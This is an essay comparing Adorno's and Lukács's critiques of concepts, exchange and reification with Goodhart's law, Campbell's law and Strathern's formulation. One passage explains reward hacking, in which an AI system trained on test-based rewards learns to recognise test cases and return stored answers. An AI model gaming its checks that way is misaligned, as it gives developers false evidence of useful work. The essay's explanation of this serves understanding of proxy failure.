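# Adorno's Critique of Quantification and Goodhart's Law

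## Adorno, Goodhart and the question of measurement

Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) was a German philosopher, sociologist and music critic. He argued that people who sort things under general concepts, or trade them at a price, treat unlike things as equivalent and lose sight of whatever does not fit. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the law to explain why a system trained to earn a high score can do something its designers never wanted. Both ideas concern what people lose when they let a number or a label stand in for something else, so a reader may well take Adorno's for an early version of Goodhart's.

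### Adorno and the Frankfurt School

Adorno grew up in Frankfurt, studied philosophy there and musical composition in Vienna, and taught at Frankfurt's university for two years before the Nazis expelled him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Theodor W. Adorno*, he left Germany in 1934 and lived in Oxford, New York and southern California. In California he and the philosopher Max Horkheimer wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), which describes how reason shrank to the calculation of means and ends. He returned to Frankfurt in 1949 and published his main philosophical work, *Negative Dialectics*, in 1966. From 1958 until his death he directed the Institute for Social Research, the centre for Marxist scholarship around which the Frankfurt School formed.

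"Frankfurt School" is a loose name for several generations of thinkers who wanted to combine philosophy with social science to change society as well as describe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), the first generation drew on Karl Marx's analysis of capitalism, on Freud, and on the sociologist Max Weber's account of how bureaucracy spreads means-end reasoning. They also drew heavily on the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who used the term "reification" for the way human relations and activities come to appear as things governed by calculable laws. On the whole, they did not oppose empirical research. In a 1937 essay, Horkheimer criticized social scientists for taking the existing order as given and ignoring the part their own work played in it, which is different from calling their findings false. Adorno himself worked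 with a team of Berkeley psychologists on *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a study that measured attitudes on a numerical scale, and any description of him as opposed to quantification has to account for it.

### What a price leaves out

Adorno's objection to exchange starts from Marx, who distinguished two kinds of value in a commodity, meaning something people make to sell. Its use value is what it is good for, and its exchange value is the ratio at which it trades for other things. In the pages of *Capital* that lead up to *The Fetishism of the Commodity and Its Secret*, Marx sets 20 yards of linen equal to one coat, and also to £2, so £2 can buy either the linen or the coat.

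Marx held that the coat and the uncut linen are equal in value because producing each takes the same amount of socially necessary labour. The equation leaves out differences in use, such as the coat's ability to keep out rain, and the difference between weaving and tailoring. In his account, the price therefore expresses two distinct kinds of work as quantities of one substance.

In *Capital* (1867), Marx remarks that a commodity seems trivial at first sight and that there is nothing mysterious about it as a use value. It becomes puzzling when it is exchanged. Buyers and sellers treat the £2 price of some linen as a property of the linen, much like its weight, although the ratio at which linen exchanges for money depends on how people have organized their work and trade. Marx called this commodity fetishism, by analogy with religions in which people take the products of their own minds for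 independent beings.

Nobody in the example has cheated, and £2 may be the right price, but the linen still has qualities and a history that the figure omits. Goodhart's law concerns a number that used to be informative and no longer is, whereas Marx's point about the price of linen holds even if it still works well as a price.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. The Bank of England hired Goodhart as a specialist in monetary economics in 1968. Economists then disagreed about whether anyone could predict the demand for money, which is the amount of cash and bank deposits people choose to hold given their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that he and his colleagues estimated this relationship from British data and reported in 1970 that it looked quite stable. The Bank used this result to argue for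 lifting its direct controls on lending, which had been in force more or less continuously since 1939. If interest rates affected the quantity of money predictably, the Bank could rely on them alone. It introduced the new system in 1971.

Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. The Bank had chosen broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, as its main gauge of monetary conditions. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than would be expected from incomes and interest rates. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the growth to the reform itself, which had freed banks to compete for deposits. Banks offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing what they borrowed. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen, grew as predicted. Similar relationships became unreliable in most developed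 countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdown almost always affected whichever definition of money the central bank preferred as its indicator. He turned the observation into what he calls "a jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

The wording of that footnote has changed over time. The abstract of a later article by Goodhart (2006) states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, quote the 1975 remark with "start to collapse". In his memoir, Goodhart drops "tend to", which allowed for exceptions, and writes that the regularity "will collapse" whenever a government seeks to rely on it.

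None of these versions mentions a measure that somebody is trying to maximize. The British banks were trying to gain market share, and on Goodhart's account they had no interest in making the Bank of England's figures look good or bad. A forecast failed because a pattern in past behaviour did not continue after the rules governing that behaviour changed.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, came closer to the modern meaning. In the 1970s he proposed two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. The more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably has priority over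 Goodhart.

Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes are good. Police departments in parts of the United States were under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of reported crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could bargain for a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist who documented the practice believed that many of those confessions were false. The practice raised the clearance rate but made it less accurate, and it led courts to reward burglars for confessing to more crimes. Campbell wanted more evaluation of social programmes, with outside evaluators to catch abuses, and did not conclude that governments should stop counting. He also wanted researchers to find out why some statistics, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to this kind of distortion.

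The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had put the idea in nearly the same words in a book chapter on accountability the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects to get one. Strathern also complains more broadly that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits", which is closer to Campbell's second law than to anything in Goodhart's footnote.

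"Goodhart's law" therefore covers at least two claims, that a number becomes less informative under pressure and that the activity it measures gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant suggest that people use the term so broadly that it may have become ambiguous. One claim can be true without the other, as a worked example shows.

### Proxies, rewards and how they fail

Suppose a school district wants children to learn and judges its schools by test scores. The scores are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective of learning, which is hard to measure.

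In an invented example, a teacher has ten hours a week with a class and spends eight on ordinary lessons, leaving two free. An hour of ordinary lessons adds 2 points to the test score and 2 units of learning. An hour of drill on likely test questions adds 3 points but only half a unit of learning. At first, the class gains 16 points and 16 units of learning a week.

Then the district starts to reward high scores. The teacher fills the two free hours with drill, and the class gains 22 points and 17 units. The children are slightly better off, but the score has risen by 6 while learning has risen by 1. The score has already become a poorer guide to learning, which is enough to satisfy Strathern's sentence. If the district now ties salaries to scores, the teacher can raise the score further by replacing all ordinary lessons with drill. Ten hours of drill yield 30 points and 5 units of learning.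 This is proxy failure, in which raising the proxy eventually lowers the true objective. The second stage differs from the first in optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects or changes outcomes to raise a score. If drill had taught the children as much as lessons did, no amount of pressure would have done harm, and a good deal of mathematical work goes into finding the conditions under which pressure is harmful.

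Campbell reported a similar real case. Schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and agreed to pay them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions that would appear on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable under ordinary teaching but lost their value once the score became the goal.

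A company that trains an AI system can end up in the school district's position. Suppose it wants a system that writes useful computer programs. During training, the system produces many programs, and software automatically tests each one and gives it a score, called the reward, based on how many tests it passes. The training process then adjusts the system to make it more likely to produce programs like those that scored well, and repeats this many times. Useful programs are the true objective, and the reward is the proxy. Each round of adjustment adds optimization pressure.

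The tests can check only some of the situations that a user will meet, so a program may pass all of them and still be useless. Researchers call this gap reward misspecification, meaning that the designers have given the system a reward that differs from what they want. The gap exists before training begins and may never matter, but it does if the system comes to produce programs that recognize the test cases and return stored answers, as the Texarkana pupils did. Scoring well on the reward in ways the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The system can do this without understanding that it is cheating, because the adjustments made in training will favour stored answers if they score well.

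Economic planners knew the pattern long before anyone trained such systems. Hood and Piotrowska retell a possibly apocryphal story of a 1950s Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail. The nail is real and no rule forbids it, as they point out, but it is not what the planners wanted.

### Three readings of Adorno

Adorno described the kind of gap that exists between a proxy and its objective, but describing that gap is not the same as foreseeing proxy failure. He wrote about concepts and prices that fail to capture what they stand for, and a proxy also fails to capture its objective. The contractors' defence in Texarkana, that the goal simply was the score, looks very like what Adorno called identity thinking, in which people treat a thing as fully captured by the concept it falls under. In the invented classroom, however, the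 gap already existed while the teacher was still giving ordinary lessons, and it did no damage. To have foreseen proxy failure, Adorno would need to have said something about what happens to the gap when people try to improve the number.

Others might read Adorno as rejecting measurement itself. On that reading, his critique would cover every proxy failure, but only because he condemned every measure, including the ones that work. A school district could not use such a critique to decide which tests to keep.

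Adorno may instead have objected to something that Goodhart's law does not describe. If nobody could game a test, and it kept tracking learning however hard teachers pushed, the problem would be solved for Goodhart, Campbell and the engineers. Adorno might still object that the district had made different children comparable on a single scale and had come to see in each child only what the scale registers, much as the correct price of linen leaves out the weaver. If this was his view, better proxies would not resolve his objection, and evidence that proxies fail would not show that he was right.

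Adorno died six years before Goodhart's footnote, and there seems to be no sustained published comparison of the two. Any link between them has to rest on separate evidence about each, and that evidence varies in kind. Adorno's texts show what he claimed, but not whether it is true. The records of his own empirical work, on radio listeners and on prejudice, show how he treated numbers when he had to use them, and are probably the best check on the idea that he rejected them outright. Mathematical models show which assumptions lead to proxy failure, without showing how often those assumptions hold. The cleanest evidence for proxy failure comes from experiments on AI systems, where researchers can often specify the true objective themselves and watch it fall as the reward rises. These experiments are less informative about people, who know that somebody is measuring them and may come to care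 about the number for its own sake.

Field studies of schools and universities under ranking and audit show people responding in this way, but in these settings the effect of the measure is harder to separate from other influences. Commercial media that companies tune to hold people's attention come closest to what Adorno wrote about. Their true objective is also the most disputed, because a company can count the hours people spend watching but has no agreed way to judge whether those hours were worthwhile.

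## Lukács on reification and the limits of calculation

Georg Lukács (1885–1971), one of the writers Adorno drew on, came close to claiming that calculation breaks down because of what it leaves out. He wrote literary criticism and belonged to Max Weber's circle in Heidelberg before joining the Communist Party in 1918. He served in Hungary's short-lived revolutionary government of 1919 and fled to Vienna when it fell. His long essay *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat* (1923) appeared in the collection *History and Class Consciousness*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács*, it deeply impressed the major critical theorists of the time.

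### From the commodity to the measured hour

Lukács starts from commodity fetishism, in which buyers and sellers mistake a relation between people for a property of things. Marx had used the idea mainly to explain how goods appear on a market, and Lukács extended it to the rest of life. He notes that people have traded since early times, but at first mostly at the borders between communities, and this trade did not determine how either community worked or governed itself. That changes when a society meets nearly all its needs through exchange, and above all when most people live by selling their capacity to work, which gives someone a reason to calculate what an hour of that work is worth.

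A hypothetical spinning mill illustrates the steps that follow. A craftsman who makes a whole article learns from experience roughly how long each part takes. The mill-owner splits spinning into small operations, times each one and sets every spinner a quota. This turns the rough average into a fixed fact about the job. One spinner may be slow and careful, and another may have her own way of joining a broken thread, but under the quota these differences count as what Lukács calls "mere sources of error".

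Marx had written that in machine production one man's hour of work is worth just as much as any other's, so only the quantity of time counts. Lukács adds that time comes to resemble space, becoming a container of fixed length that the owner fills with units of output.

The spinner watches a process that runs by its own rules, and she steps in when a thread breaks. Lukács calls her attitude "contemplative", though he remarks in a note that this kind of contemplation can be more demanding and demoralising than active work. He thinks the owner differs from her only in degree. The owner also faces laws he did not make, the laws of the market, and his activity consists of working out their effects and protecting himself against accidents. Lukács uses the term reification for this condition, in which people can exploit the laws that govern their own activity but cannot change them.

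### Weber's judge and Honneth's tennis player

To explain how this attitude spread beyond the factory, Lukács relied on Weber's account of rationalization, the process by which general rules and calculation replace custom and personal judgement. Weber argued that a firm with expensive machinery and exact accounts needs courts and offices whose decisions it can predict, which it cannot do if judges decide each case by their own sense of fairness. He compared the modern judge to a vending machine in which the files and fees go in at the top and the judgment comes out at the bottom, with reasons attached.

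Lukács kept the description and tied it to the commodity. Kinzel (2026) points out in *Reification, Abstraction, Idealism* that he did not mean that everything acquires a price. A tax office sells nothing, but an official who handles every case as an instance of a general rule does much the same thing as the mill-owner with his quotas. Lukács thought journalism was the most grotesque example because journalists sell their temperament and convictions.

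In *Reification*, the text of his Berkeley lectures, the philosopher Axel Honneth (2006) doubts that trade can explain as much as Lukács claims. He notes that Lukács wavers between two explanations. In one, capitalism requires every activity to fit the pattern of exchange. In the other, which comes from Weber, rationalization spreads under its own momentum. Honneth also thinks that Lukács condemned too much. People in modern societies need to take a detached view of one another in many settings, and a pharmacist does not wrong a patient by counting out tablets. If every detached attitude were reification, a thoroughly reified society would have no social relations left, yet Lukács himself held that some engagement with others underlies all social life.

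Honneth therefore redefines reification as a kind of forgetting. In his view, people can know others only because they were first emotionally involved with them, and they reify others when they lose sight of that. He cites research on infants, who at around nine months begin to see objects from another person's point of view. On the theories he favours, they can do this only because they are attached to that person. Honneth concedes that this evidence about how thinking begins cannot settle what adult knowledge depends on. For that he draws on the philosopher Stanley Cavell's argument that nobody has understood the words "I am in pain" without hearing in them a demand for some response.

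His best illustration is a tennis player so intent on winning that she forgets her opponent is the friend for whose sake she started playing. This resembles Goodhart's law in that one narrow goal has crowded out another. But the score still accurately records who is winning, so a better way of scoring tennis would not help her.

Honneth's version has had a mixed reception. Jütten's *What is Reification?* (2010) argues that it fails on its own terms, because Honneth wants to take the word literally and also to treat reification as a social disorder rather than a moral injury. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found it somewhat misleading to call Honneth's version a reformulation of Lukács. It leaves out most of Lukács's economics, so whether and why calculation breaks down is a question about his 1923 essay.

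### Form and content

Lukács's argument depends on Immanuel Kant's distinction between form and content. Kant held that the mind orders experience through general forms, such as cause and effect, while the senses supply the content. Lukács thought that these forms cannot account for what is particular in the content or show how all the particulars make up a whole.

On Kinzel's reading, Lukács found the same division between form and content in capitalism itself. Forms such as the hour, the price and the statute work by disregarding most of what is particular about their content, such as the spinner, the yarn and the dispute in court. She argues that, in his account, this abstraction causes reification rather than resulting from it.

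Lukács's clearest example was law. Many jurists had come to hold that their discipline could work out a law's consequences, but that the law's content was a matter for history and politics. Lukács traces this view back to the German jurist Hugo, who in 1799 defended the legal basis of slavery by pointing out, correctly, that it had been the law for thousands of years.

The example is a strong objection to what legal calculation leaves out, but it isn't evidence that such calculation fails, since a slave code can remain consistent and enforceable for centuries. If Lukács had stopped there, he would have criticized an omission without making a prediction.

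### The passage on crisis

Lukács writes that the seemingly complete rationalization of life is limited by its own formalism. Each firm can calculate its costs exactly, but nobody calculates how all the firms fit together. He thinks competition depends on this ignorance, since an owner who fully understood the whole economy would in effect hold a monopoly over it. The parts of the economy are therefore connected by chance even in good years, and a crisis makes this visible to everyone.

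Lukács's most concrete illustration is a passage he quotes from Marx about yarn. A mill sells its yarn to a dealer and uses the money to start the next round of production. It may also expand and hire more spinners, whose wages add to demand. Yet the first batch may still be unsold in the dealer's warehouse. Suppose the mill sells the dealer 1,000 pounds a week and the weavers use only 800. After ten weeks, the mill's books show ten weeks of good sales, while the dealer has 2,000 pounds of unsold yarn. The books record the yarn's exchange value but omit its use value, which depends on somebody weaving it.

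Lukács also cites the Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding's criticism of theorists who explained crises purely by the proportions between quantities of capital. Hilferding said they forgot that production also requires machines, materials and labour of definite kinds, so balancing the sums is not enough. Lukács concludes that in a crisis these neglected use values suddenly become "the decisive factor", though the change is sudden only for people whose theory had left them out.

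This goes beyond the point about the slave code, because here the omitted content disrupts the system that omitted it. Lukács also expected this to recur, since he thought capitalism led repeatedly to crises. But this forecast is very loose. He does not say how much yarn must pile up, in which industries, or how long the pile can grow before the mill has to stop. It is also unclear what would count against him, since he can attribute a long calm to connections that happened to hold. Europe had been through a century of crises by 1923, so he was explaining a familiar pattern.

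Much of the passage is about economists. Lukács claims that the more exact and mathematical their theory becomes, the less they can understand a crisis. He cites Rosa Luxemburg's history of economics as evidence. The French economist François Quesnay drew up a crude table of the whole economy in the eighteenth century. By the time of David Ricardo, whose theory was far more exact, how the whole economy reproduces itself was no longer a central problem. Lukács's claim is specific enough to check, but it concerns what a method can explain, and an economy could go into crisis just as often if economists understood it perfectly.

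Lukács's purpose is another reason not to read the passage as a forecast. Westerman notes in *The Reification of Consciousness* that Lukács set aside supposedly scientific proofs that capitalism must collapse. Lukács wanted to know why workers had refused to rise in support of the revolutionary regimes in Germany and Hungary, and he looked to their consciousness for the answer. He thought a crisis gave workers an opportunity, but whether they used it depended on how well they understood their own position.

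In Lukács's yarn case, sales stand in for use, as a proxy does, and the mill expands because of its sales. Lukács was not writing about proxies, though, and the trouble has a different source than in the invented school district, where one teacher works to raise one score until it no longer tracks learning. The yarn market can go wrong without anyone distorting a measure, because many separate calculations, each correct in its own terms, do not form a coherent whole.

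The yarn case also has an obvious remedy: counting the yarn in the warehouse. Hilferding's machines and materials can be counted too, if somebody lists them by type instead of adding up their prices. So these examples show that sums of money leave out facts an economy depends on. They don't establish Lukács's stronger claim that calculation can never cover the whole of society because it must always exclude what is qualitative.

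### The charge of idealism

Lukács thought the worker was in a position to notice if figures leave something out. A longer working day is a change in a quantity to the owner, but it determines how the spinner lives, which gives her a reason the owner lacks to see past the number.

That point is modest and rather persuasive, but Lukács based large claims on it. Borrowing from G. W. F. Hegel, he argued that the proletariat, the class of wage workers, could come to recognize society as its own product. It would then be both the maker of history and the object of its own knowledge, and in knowing itself it would begin to transform the world.

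Communist officials objected almost at once. Grigory Zinoviev condemned the book at the Communist International's 1924 congress, and party intellectuals accused Lukács of idealism, meaning that he gave ideas the role in history that belonged to material conditions. Kinzel cites a sharper version from the historian Gareth Stedman Jones, who argued that if reification exists only in people's minds, a change of mind would be enough to end it. The explanation would then leave out the schools, churches and state that keep a ruling class in power.

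Kinzel thinks the charge misses Lukács's diagnosis. She argues that exchange and factory work produce the reified experience, so it is not a mistake that workers could correct by thinking harder. She sums up the split between his diagnosis and his cure as "capitalism is Kantian, the revolution is Hegelian", and she is more critical of the cure. Lukács's essays on organization describe a divided working class that may never unite, but she objects that his Hegelian language turns those divisions into stages in the growth of one consciousness.

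Lukács came to agree with part of the criticism. In a 1967 preface to the book, he called his account of the proletariat an attempt to "out-Hegel Hegel" and said that his economics had left out labour as the link between society and nature. He thought his worst error was confusing alienation with objectification. People objectify their thoughts and efforts whenever they speak or make a tool, and no society could do without this. They become alienated only when the things they make cripple or subjugate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges some of the preface's other self-criticism to be unjustified and externally motivated, and at least one recent scholar also rejects Lukács's claim that he confused alienation with objectification.

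The distinction is still useful. A timesheet or a test score is an objectification, and on the later view it does no harm merely by existing. So a critic would have to explain when it starts to do harm, which the 1923 essay never does.

Adorno shared the suspicion of idealism, but for his own reasons. In *Negative Dialectics* he argued that people who regard everything thing-like as evil, and want to dissolve it into human activity, end up hostile to whatever is different from themselves. They would do away with the nonidentical, the part of a thing that its concept does not capture. Kinzel partly defends Lukács by arguing that what Lukács called content is also what the forms of capitalism suppress, which makes it close to Adorno's nonidentical. But Lukács understood content in terms of an ethical humanism that Adorno would not have accepted.

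Adorno also doubted that reified consciousness was the root cause of people's suffering. He wrote that people suffer from social relations that leave them powerless, and only secondarily from how those relations appear to them. Lamenting reification could distract from this. He did not share the young Lukács's longing for earlier ages in which life had supposedly been whole, because he thought inhuman institutions had held those ages together too. He also conceded that reification, along with the natural sciences, had made a world without scarcity possible, which suggests that he did not oppose all calculation.

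## Adorno's argument about concepts, exchange and what they leave out

Adorno started from the everyday act of calling a thing by a general name, whereas Lukács started from the factory and extended his analysis to thought. Adorno and Horkheimer sketched the argument in the first chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and Adorno developed it in his later book.

Neither book sets the argument out in order, and this was deliberate. Adorno, in *Negative Dialectics*, rejected the idea that philosophy should be "a corpus of enumerable theorems". Stopford (2012), in *Adorno's Critique of Judgement*, likewise warns against treating his central claims as axioms, since he arrived at them by examining particular objects and concepts. A numbered version does lose something, but it shows which steps are commonplace and which need defending:

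1. To think about a thing is to identify it, which means bringing it under a concept.
2. A concept picks out what its instances have in common.
3. Every instance also has features that the concept leaves out.
4. People tend to forget this and take the concept for the thing.
5. When they do, their judgement is false as a complete account of the thing, even if every part of it is correct.

Suppose a benefits office files a man as "unemployed". The label is correct because he has no job, but he also bakes well, looks after his mother and dreads the telephone. An official who treats the label as all there is to know about him is doing what Adorno calls identity thinking. In Adorno's terms, the official can then say what the man is an example of, but not what he is. The other facts about him are part of what Adorno calls the nonidentical. Adorno does not object to an official who uses the label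 and keeps those facts in mind.

Adorno thought concepts were indispensable. The French philosopher Henri Bergson had tried to avoid them through a separate, intuitive kind of knowledge. Adorno shared Bergson's dislike of rigid concepts, but thought that intuitions succeed only occasionally and that Bergson still needed ordinary reasoning to make use of them.

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* argues that people forget what a label leaves out because of a long history of fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, early humans tried to cope with a threatening nature by imitating it, and later by making sacrifices to the gods. A sacrifice might use a substitute, such as a hind in place of a daughter, which works only if the two count as equivalent. Horkheimer and Adorno saw this as a step towards logic. Much later, scientists began to treat each thing as an instance of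 a general law. This gave people power over nature but left them in a closed world where every event is a repetition, much like the world of the myths.

The story is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. Legends about sacrifice are a poor guide to how early people thought. Even if fear did teach people to classify things, they could still have remembered that their labels were incomplete.

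*Negative Dialectics* explains this more directly. Adorno wrote that the more people reduce a thing to an example of its kind, the more they imagine that they have the thing itself and have added nothing to it. For example, officials created the category "unemployed", but it comes to look like a plain fact about the man it is applied to. Adorno also claimed that the more relentlessly identity thinking is applied to an object, the further it moves from that object. This sounds a little like Goodhart's law, but he doesn't explain how it would happen.

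### More and less than the concept

Adorno wrote that the individual is "both more and less" than the general description. His example is the judgement that someone is a free man. The man has many qualities besides his freedom, so he is more than the concept. He is also less than it, because people mean more by "freedom" than is true of him, or of anybody yet.

Marx gives an example in a passage that Manning's *On the bourgeois concept of real abstraction* (2025) quotes for another purpose. A wage worker can leave any employer whenever he likes, but he cannot leave employers as a class, because he has nothing to live on except what one of them pays him. It is correct to call him free, as a serf was not, but anyone who takes the word seriously will also notice that he lacks much of what it means.

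The two mismatches call for different remedies. If a label leaves out that a man can bake, a better description can include it, but if he falls short of freedom, his circumstances have to change. Adorno uses the word "nonidentity" for both, which makes him unnecessarily hard to follow. He also suggests that every identifying judgement worth making contains some hope of this kind. That seems too strong, because it fits "free", "equal" and "human" but not "unemployed", which doesn't describe an ideal.

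The example also explains his hostility to what he called "operational" definitions, which define a concept by a procedure for applying it. A researcher might define a person's freedom as the number of jobs he may legally take. The wage worker would score very well, but the definition would leave out the way in which he is unfree. Adorno objected that such definitions narrow a concept to make it useful, and his objection holds even if the count is accurate and nobody games it.

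### The charge of triviality

Everyone knows that concepts are general, so readers may reasonably ask whether Adorno's claim that they leave something out is new. Even *Adorno's Philosophy of the Nonidentical*, a book on the idea, grants that it may seem banal, "a simple asterisk added to the concept".

Adorno considered a sharper version of the objection, which he attributed to Aristotelian critics of Hegel such as F. A. Trendelenburg, and to the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce. They complained that dialectics, Hegel's method of thinking through contradictions, turns every mere difference into a contradiction. A man can be unemployed and bake well, for example, without any contradiction. Adorno replied that differences look like contradictions as long as people insist on fitting everything into one unified account. The man's baking contradicts the office's claim if the office says that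 its file captures him, but not if it claims only to know whether he has a job.

This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on the claim that people forget. Hegel was a real opponent for Adorno because, as Adorno read him, he held that thought could eventually absorb whatever seemed foreign to it. It is much less obvious that benefits officials believe anything similar, since most would probably agree at once that there is more to a claimant than his file.

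Adorno's best answer is that what people believe may not matter, because they can remember what a category leaves out and still act as though they had forgotten. The official can know all about the baking but have to pay the man the rate for his category, just as a baker who knows that no two loaves are alike has to sell them at the going price. To explain why people act this way, Adorno turned from concepts to trade.

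### The exchange principle

Adorno's "exchange principle" is the social rule that treats qualitatively different things and labours as equivalent. In *Negative Dialectics* he describes it as reducing human labour to the abstract general concept of average labour time, so that weaving and tailoring, Marx's examples, become two instances of one concept. He held that this principle and the principle of identification are related from the beginning, and that exchange is the social model for identification. He added that one of the two could not exist without the other, though Dennis Redmond's English translation leaves it unclear which depends on which.

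Adorno also thought that exchange involves a falsehood. The parties to a trade are supposed to give each other equal values. Suppose a baker's assistant works eight hours for a wage that buys goods which took five hours to make. On Marx's theory, the wage is a fair price for the assistant's capacity to work for a day, yet the employer gets three hours of labour for nothing. Adorno called exchange real but "objectively untrue" because it violates its own principle of equality. He wanted exchange to become fair, not for people to stop comparing things.

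The charge of falsehood depends on Marx's view that labour time determines value, which most economists now reject. The point about equivalence holds without that view, because a price puts a loaf on the same scale as a haircut regardless of what determines the price.

### Sohn-Rethel and the coat in the window

Adorno took part of his idea that trade and thought are connected from his friend Alfred Sohn-Rethel, a German Marxist. Kant had argued that all experience depends on a general "I", the transcendental subject, that orders it. Adorno credits Sohn-Rethel as the first to point out that the activity Kant ascribed to this "I" conceals the labour of society.

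In *Intellectual and Manual Labour*, Sohn-Rethel asks whether abstraction can take place outside thought. He begins by observing that nobody can use a thing and exchange it at the same time. While a coat is for sale in a shop window, no one may wear it out, and everyone assumes that moths and damp won't damage it either, since the price holds only as long as the coat stays the same.

The customers, meanwhile, think about the coat in concrete terms, such as whether it will keep out the rain. But when one of them pays, buyer and seller treat the coat and the money as equal, and the coat's warmth plays no part in that act. Sohn-Rethel calls this "an abstraction not in mind, but in fact". He thought they could not notice it at the time because they were busy thinking about the coat.

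People notice this abstraction later, in the form of money. A coin has a weight, a colour and a stamp, but nobody can see or touch what makes it money, its ability to stand in for any commodity. According to the research blog Progress in Political Economy, Sohn-Rethel traced the abstraction to the introduction of coinage in Greece in about 680 BC. Greek philosophy followed, with concepts that also disregard everything the senses perceive. He argued that these concepts, and later those of mathematical science, share "true identity" with the elements of the act of exchange, rather than just resembling them. On this account, people were already performing the abstraction when they traded, before anyone formulated it in thought.

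The argument is ingenious, but the coincidence of dates is nearly its only historical evidence. Sohn-Rethel openly says that such a thesis cannot draw on factual evidence and has to rely on reasoning. Other Marxists have accepted the general idea but disputed where the abstraction comes from. Manning lists critics, including Moishe Postone and John Milios, who place its origin in capitalist production, and others who suggest technology.

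Manning also objects to the contrast that defenders of "real abstraction" draw with an ordinary concept such as "tree". They argue that people form the concept of a tree in their heads but carry out the abstraction of labour in what they do, whether they know it or not. Manning replies that the concept of a tree also rests on something outside the head, the way trees grow, and that people carry out friendship and marriage in their behaviour too. Manning also thinks the term has become a substitute for explanation. Writers who call the state or money a real abstraction feel that they have accounted for its power and stop asking how it works.

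The warning is fair, but one difference remains despite the objection. Trees would have trunks even if nobody had ever compared them, while a coat and a sum of money are equal only because people trade them. This difference is enough for Adorno's argument, which depends on a practice that makes unlike things equivalent, not on a special kind of entity.

### Which came first

People had general words for animals, plants and relatives long before there were coins, and small children learn such words before they buy anything. So Adorno was wrong if he meant that exchange caused people to think in concepts.

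Sohn-Rethel made a narrower claim, about the origin of the very abstract concepts of philosophy and science. The order of events could in principle count against it, since an elaborate science in a society without markets would be a counterexample. He considered ancient Egypt, where scribes collected the peasants' surplus grain for the Pharaoh and stored it, so that neither peasants nor scribes could use it. There was no market, but the grain had to stay unchanged in the store, like the coat in the window. He held that this similarity accounts for the early science of Egypt and Babylonia. But if tribute can have the same effect as trade, then trade is not what matters, and it becomes hard to imagine a large ancient society that would refute him.

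Adorno's argument does not require markets to have come before abstract thought. In the first chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a hind is sacrificed in place of a daughter well before there is any commodity production, and Horkheimer and Adorno already treat this substitution as a beginning of both exchange and abstraction. Adorno's language of kinship and of a social model in *Negative Dialectics* also suggests that exchange and conceptual thought share a structure, more than that one causes the other. Serrano, in *O conceito de teoria em Adorno*, distinguishes Adorno from Sohn-Rethel on similar grounds. He argues that exchange matters to Adorno as the principle by which society becomes independent of the people in it, and contrasts this with Sohn-Rethel's real abstraction.

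Sorting and pricing both ignore differences, but this common structure could still be only an analogy. Sieving flour ignores differences too, and nobody takes that as evidence that sieving shapes how people think. To establish more than an analogy, Adorno would have to show that sorting affects pricing or that pricing affects sorting.

Exchange most plausibly affects how people use concepts. It might explain why they disregard what a concept leaves out, though it cannot explain why they have concepts. People in a society that meets most of its needs through exchange have a constant practical reason to act as if the category were enough. A baker who prices each loaf on its merits, for example, will lose time and customers. Researchers could test whether exchange has this effect, for instance by studying whether people who depend more on markets rely more on labels when they judge one another.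 Adorno offers no evidence of that kind.

### Criticism from within

If nobody can think without concepts, a critic of identity thinking has to use them too. Adorno's main method was determinate negation, a term he took from Hegel. It means showing a specific gap between what people claim when they apply a concept and what is true, and learning from that gap. When wage workers are called free, for example, the critic takes what people already mean by "free" and shows where the workers' situation falls short of it, without declaring freedom an illusion or bringing in a rival ideal.

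Adorno rejected Hegel's view that negating a negation produces something positive. He compared it to the arithmetic rule that minus times minus makes plus, which he thought did not carry over. Showing that the wage worker is not fully free does not show what full freedom would be, still less that some existing institution provides it. Adorno did allow that a person who knows exactly what is wrong with an idea already has, in a sense, what it lacked. But that describes how people learn and does not guarantee that the world will improve.

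The philosopher Michael Rosen objected that without Hegel's positive result, Adorno's method has nothing to drive it forward. Stopford answers with the example of Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal that Duchamp submitted to an exhibition as a work of art. He argues that if Adorno's method explains well how people judge an object to be an artwork, there is some reason to think the method works. This support is limited, because *Fountain* is famous for not fitting easily under the concept of an artwork, and a method could explain it well but be of little use to a benefits office.

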